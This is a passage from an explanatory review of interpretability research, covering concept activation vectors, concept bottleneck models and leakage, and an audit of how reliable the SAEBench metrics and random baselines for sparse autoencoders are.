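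One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. Another likely reason is non-identifiability again, because a layer usually has far more numbers than the analyst has photographs, and many directions therefore separate the examples equally well. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using photographs similar to the model's training data, which narrows the choice of direction but doesn't make it unique.

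A probe can also learn features that often appear alongside a concept instead of the concept itself. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this by training a probe for a concept such as "horse", collecting photographs without horses that the probe wrongly flagged, and training a second probe with those as its positive examples. Over 148 concepts, these second probes still detected the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, partly because the first probe had already classified all of the second probe's positive examples as "horse". Still, the result means that accuracy alone does not show that a vector represents its concept. The paper proposes checking which part of the image the vector responds to, and reports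 better alignment for probes that take account of where the concept is in the image and tolerate shifts in its position.

Another layer of the same network can give a different answer. In one image classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network, while earlier layers seemed insensitive to them. Probes detected stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. To measure how often this happens, they used

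agreement = |2 × (share of layers that score above the random-vector baseline) − 1|

which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. Agreement averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts and six classes, and was 0.5 or less in 14 per cent of cases. With four layers, 0.5 means that one layer dissents, and coin flips would average 0.375. Disagreement need not be a mistake, because deeper layers may represent a different aspect of the concept, but it does mean that a claim about stripes should name the layer.

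Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise, among other things, striped triangles. "Red" received a high TCAV score for that class, although colour is not part of its definition. They inferred that the score came from the overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle", because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This is plausible but not certain, since every red shape was a triangle and the network could have used red as extra evidence without making any errors.

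*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that the usual methods fit each concept vector independently, and proposes separating the vectors afterwards. This may help when concepts often but not always occur together. If red and triangle always occur together, the photographs provide no information for distinguishing their directions.

A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the photographs. Vectors trained on stripes at the left of an image mostly reflect that side. Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to test whether a network's sensitivity to stripes depends on their position. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", it did. Vectors trained on stripes at the left scored high, while those trained on stripes at the right often did not differ from the baseline.

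TCAV scores can look right even when the concept vectors behind them are unreliable. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. As expected, irregular features counted towards malignancy, and many scores were consistent across layers. But when the negative examples were random images, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. When the negative examples were images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but concepts with opposite meanings often got the most similar vectors. This was probably because "regular" and "irregular" shared the same negative examples, so both vectors partly meant "feature present". They concluded that neither set of vectors could support meaningful scores.

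### Present or used?

Even a perfect probe shows only that a layer contains some information, not that the network uses it. Suppose the first number in an activation records stripes, the second records grassland, and the zebra score depends only on the second. A probe could detect stripes perfectly from the first number, even though that number doesn't affect the zebra score.

Control tasks address the worry that a probe learns the task itself instead of reading out what the layer encodes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The analyst gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and predicts the random labels with 92 per cent. The gap is only 5 points, so much of the probe's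 accuracy on parts of speech may come from memorising words. A simpler probe that scored 96 per cent on parts of speech and 70 per cent on the random labels would be better evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. A control task cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

Concept erasure tests use by taking the information away. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe could find the property. For a direction v of length one, each removal is

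x′ = x − (x·v)v

To remove the direction v = (0.8, 0.6) from x = (5, 0), subtract (x·v)v. Here x·v is 4, so the result is x′ = (1.8, −2.4), which has no component along v. If removing a set of directions worsens the network's predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, the network was using something in those directions. In BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on that property.

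Later methods, such as LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), do the linear removal in one step and change the activations as little as possible. The test can still understate how much the network uses a property if the network recovers that property in a nonlinear way. It can also overstate that use if two properties, such as "red" and "triangle", overlap, because erasing one then damages the other.

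The directional derivative in TCAV is also evidence about whether a network uses a concept, and it is better evidence than probe accuracy. Schnoor and colleagues use accuracy to assess whether the network encodes a concept and the derivative to assess whether the prediction depends on it. However, the derivative describes the effect of a small hypothetical change in the network's activations along the concept vector, so its interpretation depends on what that vector represents. In the red-triangle case, sensitivity to triangles could appear as sensitivity to red.

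Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a more general doubt about whether networks use the concepts that explanations cite. They trained linear models to detect the concepts and compared the results with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes, using a precision score adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in a standard collection and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it seems unlikely that it identifies the room by first detecting the toilet. But several weak cues can add up to a strong one, so the comparison casts doubt on such explanations without refuting them.

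### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 to make predictions depend on named concepts by design. For example, one network turns a photograph of a bird into scores for concepts such as "black wings", and a second, usually simple, network predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can read and correct the scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The model then uses this information in its prediction.

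The design fails if a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The true concept value is 1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. But if the first network gives one species 0.9 and the other 0.8, anyone who checks the scores will find them all correct, while the second network can identify every bird with a threshold of 0.85. Researchers call this leakage, and several groups described it in 2021.

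*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed a score for it that others have since adopted:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted score; label) − I(true value; label)] / H(label))

I is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, and H is the number of bits needed to identify the label. In the bird example, the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. With real models, I and H must be estimated, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

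A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Leakage was 0.052 for the standard model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two richer designs, and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, which defeats the purpose of the bottleneck.

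A more direct check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information about the image, so a model that bases its predictions on the concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage on this test for a popular model that gets its concepts without human labels. The paper's proposed design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

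The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second network receives it, which would delete the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps the model predict "male". Rounding would not help there if the name pushes the score across the threshold. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) goes further by removing the trained second network, so two classes can differ only through the concepts unique to each.

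*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs that learn from labelled concepts. It found that rounded scores leak less than graded ones, but models that round their scores are often less accurate and harder to train. Leakage also fell when the models predicted the concepts more accurately. Across the designs, models with high accuracy on both concepts and classes often based a concept on the wrong part of the image.

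Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. Real lists of concepts are incomplete, and a model without a concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. In tests on bird photographs, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as the list got shorter. On this view, a leaky model is acceptable if its predictions still improve when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this by penalising errors the model makes after all its concepts are set to their true values. This is a good defence of leaky models as tools but a weaker defence of them as explanations, because a person who reads "black wings: 0.9" still cannot tell why the model chose one species over another.

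### Automatic extraction and tests with people

TCAV requires somebody to think of the concept first. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, removed that requirement for images. It cuts photographs of one class into patches of several sizes, runs the patches through the network, groups those with similar activations, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. A person looks at a group and names it. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), replaces the grouping with a factorisation:

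A ≈ U·W

Each row of A is the activation for one patch, each row of W is a concept direction, and U records how much of each concept every patch contains, with no negative numbers allowed. CRAFT then varies the amounts in U to test which concepts affect the output. This structure resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, and some concept bottleneck models now use sparse autoencoders to find their concepts. Alshami and colleagues found these concepts more coherent than those of other label-free designs. Newer extraction methods still rely on the older tools. For example, *ConEx* (2026) discovers concepts automatically, then builds a concept activation vector for each from a difference of averages.

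A helpful explanation should let a person predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this sort with 50 people, using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. Participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network 52 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The study did not test TCAV, so it is not evidence for or against concept-based explanations.

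Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept-based explanations with 125 people. Participants marked which concepts they saw in an image, and the explanation turned their marks into a score for each of four classes. The highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction 64.8 per cent of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6 per cent with 32. A comparison group saw only example images for each class and reached 60.0 per cent, in less time. If the study's four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point gap between the 8-concept and example-only results is smaller than its standard error of roughly 7 points. The test also favoured concepts, because it used only images on which the explanation gave the right answer when the concepts were marked correctly. People recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries and 57 per cent when it had 32, which is a problem for methods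 that use hundreds of concepts.

Results for automatic extraction are somewhat better. Fel and colleagues reported that CRAFT significantly helped people predict a model's behavior in two of three test scenarios. Studies like these are slow and expensive, so Poché and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the people with language models, which try to predict the explained model's outputs from the concepts. They found that the rankings of explanation methods were consistent across language models. This helps in choosing between methods, but it doesn't establish that people would benefit in the same way. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that with a simulated reader it is hard to tell whether correct predictions come from a good description or from the simulator's own skill at finding patterns. Running the same simulator with no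 explanation, and again with a scrambled one, would give the baselines needed to separate the two.

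## What do the standard scores for sparse autoencoders measure, and how reliable are they?

Researchers cannot check a new sparse autoencoder against a list of the language model's true features, so they compare it with earlier ones using proxies, which are measurements that ought to rise as an autoencoder gets better at finding features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight such evaluations and ran them on more than 200 autoencoders. It became the standard suite for comparing designs, so any faults in its measures affect which designs researchers believe work.

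### The measures in SAEBench

The oldest proxy is reconstruction: how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations with a given number of active latents. Explained variance is one version. Another swaps the reconstruction into the language model while it runs and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95. A high score is supposed to show that the autoencoder keeps the information the model needs, but the latents may still be meaningless. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation, yet it would explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*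 reports a less extreme failure on synthetic data, where three of four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

K-sparse probing tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as "this text is in French". The analyst finds the k latents whose average values differ most between French and other texts, trains a probe on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this for 35 tasks from five datasets, and a later version uses 113 datasets. High accuracy with k = 1 is meant to show that the autoencoder has a latent specifically for the concept, but the result depends on the comparison texts. For example, a latent for Romance languages would detect French very well among English and German documents.

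Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an autoencoder keeps two concepts apart. The analyst trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. The analyst then removes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the probe on a balanced set of biographies:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

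The best accuracy comes from a probe trained on the profession without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the best is 0.9, the score is (0.7 - 0.6) / (0.9 - 0.6), or about 0.33. A high score is supposed to show that a few latents contain the gender information and little else.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The analyst trains one probe per profession, removes the latents that matter most to the "nurse" probe, and compares how much accuracy each probe loses. If the nurse probe loses 20 points and the others lose 4 on average, the score is 0.16. A high score is supposed to mean that each profession has its own set of latents.

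RAVEL tests the language model's answers instead of a probe's. The analyst copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) while still answering that people there speak French (the isolation score). The disentanglement score averages the two. A high score is supposed to show that the autoencoder stores separate facts in separate latents and that editing those latents changes the model's answers. A more flexible method trained for this task scored 0.87.

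Absorption, which the Matryoshka nesting rule addresses, occurs when a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one is active instead. SAEBench measures it using the first letters of words. For example, a probe gives a direction for "starts with S", and the analyst calculates how much of that direction comes from the main S latents and how much from others, such as a latent for the word "short". If the main latents contribute 1 unit and the others 3, absorption for that word is 3/4. SAEBench reports one minus the average absorption, so a high score is supposed to show that general latents have few arbitrary gaps.

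The remaining evaluations cover removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model and predicting a latent's activity from a written description.

These measures often rank autoencoder designs differently than reconstruction does, so the choice of design depends on which measures one trusts. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they did best on five of the eight evaluations at the usual levels of sparsity. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs had improved reconstruction without improving sparse probing under difficult conditions.

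### Running the same evaluation again

In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). In the first of three tests, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents, and changed only the seed. Any variation in the scores therefore came from the evaluation.

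The spread gives a smallest reliable difference, which is the gap that two autoencoders must exceed, with one run each, before the gap counts as real at the usual 95 per cent level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

Here s is the standard deviation across the five runs. The √2 is there because both scores vary, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

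| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
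| Automated description scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. RAVEL's disentanglement score is far steadier than its cause score, even though it is the average of the cause and isolation scores. This can happen only if the isolation score tends to fall when the cause score rises, so that the changes partly cancel in the average.

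Suppose two autoencoders score 0.722 and 0.745 on one-latent sparse probing. The gap of 0.023 is below the 0.035 threshold, so it does not show that the second is better. If the two were equally good, single runs would still differ by at least this much about one time in seven. Running the evaluation three times on each would lower the threshold to 2.78 × √(2/3) × 0.009 ≈ 0.020 if the spread stayed the same, and an average gap of 0.023 would slightly exceed it.

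These thresholds are a rule of thumb because the standard deviation depends on the autoencoder. On a smaller Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, the standard deviation for one-latent probing was 0.004 instead of 0.009. That would lower the threshold to about 0.016, and the single-run gap of 0.023 would exceed it. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for each autoencoder when the result matters.

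### Scores during training

A score gap between two particular autoencoders can be reliable but still be weak evidence about their designs, because training the same design with another seed might reverse it. In a second test, Chanin therefore tracked scores through training.

The first group had four clearly different autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version, each with an average of 50 or 100 active latents. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and Chanin scored it at 28 points along the way. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, description scoring and RAVEL's disentanglement score improved with training. SCR and TPP did not:

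- With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell as training went on for all four autoencoders. With ten or fewer removed, it rose.
- With 50 or more latents removed, SCR also fell for all four. At its standard setting of ten, it still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

This contradicts an earlier finding by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), who reported with the release of a test version of *SAEBench* that scores consistently rose through training on average. However, they had tested different autoencoders.

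Chanin takes the declines as evidence against the measures, since more training should not make an autoencoder worse. That is probably right, but the declines alone don't prove that the measures are bad. Karvonen and colleagues had also noted that absorption increases with training, so an autoencoder might really get worse at separating some concepts while it gets better at reconstruction.

The autoencoders in the second group were harder to tell apart. They were four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and divided the variation in every score into differences between variants, between seeds, and between points in the same training run. If the scores were pure noise, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance of differences between variants accounting for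 more than 20 per cent of the variation.

Only seven of 34 measures passed that mark. Four are basic statistics: explained variance, two other measures of reconstruction, and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL's disentanglement score and two scores from the 113-dataset version of probing, one using a single latent and the other using five. In the original one-latent probing, the variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variation and the training seed for 71 per cent. Even a statistically reliable gap of 0.023 between two similar designs could therefore easily come from random differences between training runs.

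For nine of the 34 measures, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This is weak evidence that the measures are unreliable, because picking winners at random would give three different ones in 37.5 per cent of cases, or for about 13 measures. The division of the variation is better evidence, but it is also limited, because the four variants might be equally good at finding features, in which case a sound measure should fail to separate them. The test does establish that a researcher who runs most of these measures once on similar autoencoders has little basis for announcing a winner.

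The measures also agreed with each other only when the autoencoders were very different. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 in the first group and 0.08 in the second.

### Data with known features

A score could be steady and rise with training but still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin needed autoencoders whose true quality was known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had introduced a source of artificial activations for such purposes, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions.

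Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, with four children per parent, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog, and no two children of the same parent can be active together. The other 5,504 features are outside the trees. Some features are active more often than others, and about 34 are active at once. Apart from a constant offset, the activations follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because those trained on real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

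Two scores compare an autoencoder with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities. Pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would give 0.7. The F1 score tests whether latents are active at the right times. If a latent's feature is present 90 per cent of the times the latent is active, and the latent catches 60 per cent of the feature's appearances, then

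F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72

The best sparse autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their scores show that the activations contained enough information for a simple linear method to do better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a failure of the linear representation hypothesis cannot explain the autoencoders' imperfect scores, because the artificial features were constructed as directions.

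The experiment also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the right features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. They had the best reconstruction of any design but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

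In the audit's third test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this artificial data, adapted sparse probing, TPP and SCR to it, and checked whether the adapted metrics ranked the autoencoders in the same order as the true scores. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Measure | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
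| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a measure as sound if it tracks either of the two true scores, because they capture different kinds of quality. Sparse probing meets this standard. With 16 latents, however, it could hardly distinguish between the autoencoders, because nearly all of them exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on single features even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

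TPP with 500 latents would also pass this rule, but it fails a control. On features that the autoencoders had no room to learn, its correlation with MCC should have been near zero but was 0.71. SCR with ten latents removed looks acceptable, but 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher on it than a perfect autoencoder built from 4,096 of the true directions. On three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

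The number of latents SCR removes may explain its reversal. If an excellent autoencoder keeps gender in one latent, removing 500 latents also removes 499 that encode something else, which damages the probe. The damage would be smaller for a worse autoencoder that spreads gender across hundreds of latents. Karvonen and colleagues focused on removing 20 latents, where the correlation was still positive, so the strongest evidence against SCR concerns larger removals than they emphasised. Chanin nevertheless advises researchers to stop using both SCR and TPP.

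### What made the best measure better, and what it misses

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing did best among the measures that go beyond reconstruction. Chanin credits two design choices. The newer version averages over 113 datasets instead of five, so the result depends less on any one of them. It also uses cross-validation, which tries several probe settings on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the best one, so an arbitrary setting has less influence. The audit didn't test the two choices separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

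Probing and description scores use only the encoder, so they provide no evidence that a latent's decoder direction is the right one to ablate or steer with. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope autoencoder. Each latent was still active on the same text, but its direction was now wrong. The 113-dataset score stayed at 0.881, the original probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the description score stayed at 0.790.

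Scores fell on the measures that do use the decoder. SCR dropped from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL's disentanglement score from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP's drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is less convincing because its standard deviation was 0.029. Because SCR and TPP have been discredited, RAVEL is the only audited measure left that tests edits to concepts, and it covers just six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates.

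Chanin could not check RAVEL or description scoring against known features, because both need real language. The audit also left out absorption and the removal of biology knowledge. Its training tests used one language model, and its comparison with known features used one family of artificial data. The makers of that data had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly they are related, so a measure that passed every test could still give wrong results for real models.

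SAEBench's maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Version 0.6.0 of the software, which dates from early May 2026, shortly before the audit, already included the 113-dataset version of probing and still listed SCR and TPP. Its documentation recommends comparing designs at several levels of sparsity, partly to guard against noise. This helps somewhat because each level requires a separate training run and a real improvement should appear in most of them, but it would not help with a measure that ranks autoencoders in the wrong order.

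## Do trained sparse autoencoders score better than random ones?

A null baseline for a sparse autoencoder can randomise either the language model or part of the autoencoder. In the first kind, researchers train an ordinary autoencoder on the activations of a language model with random weights, so any interpretable latents they find can't come from what the language model learned. In the second, they keep the trained language model and hold part of the autoencoder at random values, so a high score can't depend on training that part. Both kinds have scored surprisingly close to ordinary autoencoders trained on trained language models on standard metrics. In the second kind, though, the rest of the autoencoder is still trained, and some of these "random" autoencoders learn a great deal.

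### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with these alternatives:

- Two re-randomised versions have new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of them keeps the trained token embeddings.
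- The step-0 version is the model as it was before any training.
- The noise control is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears, so "dog" never enters the model the same way twice.

For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge where the latent was active in other text. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Training some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

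The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, where description scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found that latents from a random model could get high description scores.

Latents from the trained and randomised models differed in how many different tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a latent's activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. In its randomised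 versions, descriptions usually fitted worse the more tokens a latent responded to.

The difference is clear in examples from Heap and colleagues, who show nine latents from randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B. Each latent responds to a single token in its top examples, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* had made the same observation about an earlier set of examples. The commenter accepted the results as valid but, citing replies from other researchers, attributed them partly to the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions. That procedure can be lenient. For example, the description of the "trainers" latent also mentions units of measurement and abbreviations, neither of which appears in its top examples.

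### Why a random network has describable latents

Suppose an activation x is a sum of two feature directions, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, and a random layer multiplies it by a table of weights M:

Mx = a₁(Mw₁) + a₂(Mw₂)

Although the directions have changed, the strengths a₁ and a₂ are the same, so any features that were sparse in the input are just as sparse in the output, and an autoencoder can search for them there. Text has many sparse features, because any particular word is absent from most positions.

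Because real layers also contain nonlinear steps, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random ReLU network and trained autoencoders on the output. The output still had a good sparse reconstruction. Even structureless noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through the network, so random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. The noise control suggests that consistent embeddings are essential to the description scores, since without them even trained weights produced latents that nobody could describe.

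The label "trainers" is still correct, because the latent does detect the word. However, the label's high score is not evidence that the network had learned something about trainers.

### Recovering directions from artificial data

An autoencoder could also score well without finding the right directions in a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this first on artificial activations with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features are active at once. The autoencoders' settings were favorable because they matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

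When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three features, while TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared about once in 16 inputs and others about three times in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for roughly 50 to 59 per cent of all appearances, which helps explain how the autoencoders reconstructed so much while missing most of the features.

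This is direct evidence that the autoencoders failed to recover features, but it is less clear how far the result extends to real models. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active latents, but BatchTopK differs only in pooling that limit across a batch. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two designs had almost identical reconstruction and stability across seeds.

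The ranking of designs also changes with the set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best on their artificial data. *Sanity Checks* used data from the same benchmark but its own training settings, and Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of the four designs. Some of the failure may therefore come from the training settings rather than from sparse autoencoders in general.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

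For real activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* introduces three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns freely.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

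The team trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. But the probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK show (L0 of 160, averages over three seeds):

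| Measure | Model and layer | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Gemma, 12 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| | Llama, 16 | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Probing, 1 latent | Gemma, 12 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
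| | Llama, 16 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Causal editing | Gemma, 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| | Gemma, 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| | Llama, 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

RAVEL's editing score averages the cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would get about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained autoencoders barely exceeded 0.5, so a baseline could nearly match them by doing nothing. The comparison is more informative at Gemma's layer 12, where the trained autoencoder beat 0.5 by 0.22, the frozen encoder by 0.14 and the frozen decoder by only 0.05.

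Probing and description scores ignore the decoder, so an autoencoder with a frozen decoder is a weak baseline for them. Freezing the encoder gives a stricter test. At layer 12, the frozen-encoder autoencoder scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained one and 0.5 for guessing. Random latents thus achieved more than half of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. With five latents instead of one, the gap widened, with the frozen-encoder autoencoder scoring 0.731 and the trained one 0.849.

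The trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen encoder differed more clearly in the scores for descriptions of their latents. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder's latents averaged 0.90. Latents from the autoencoder with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder was free to learn, averaged 0.88.

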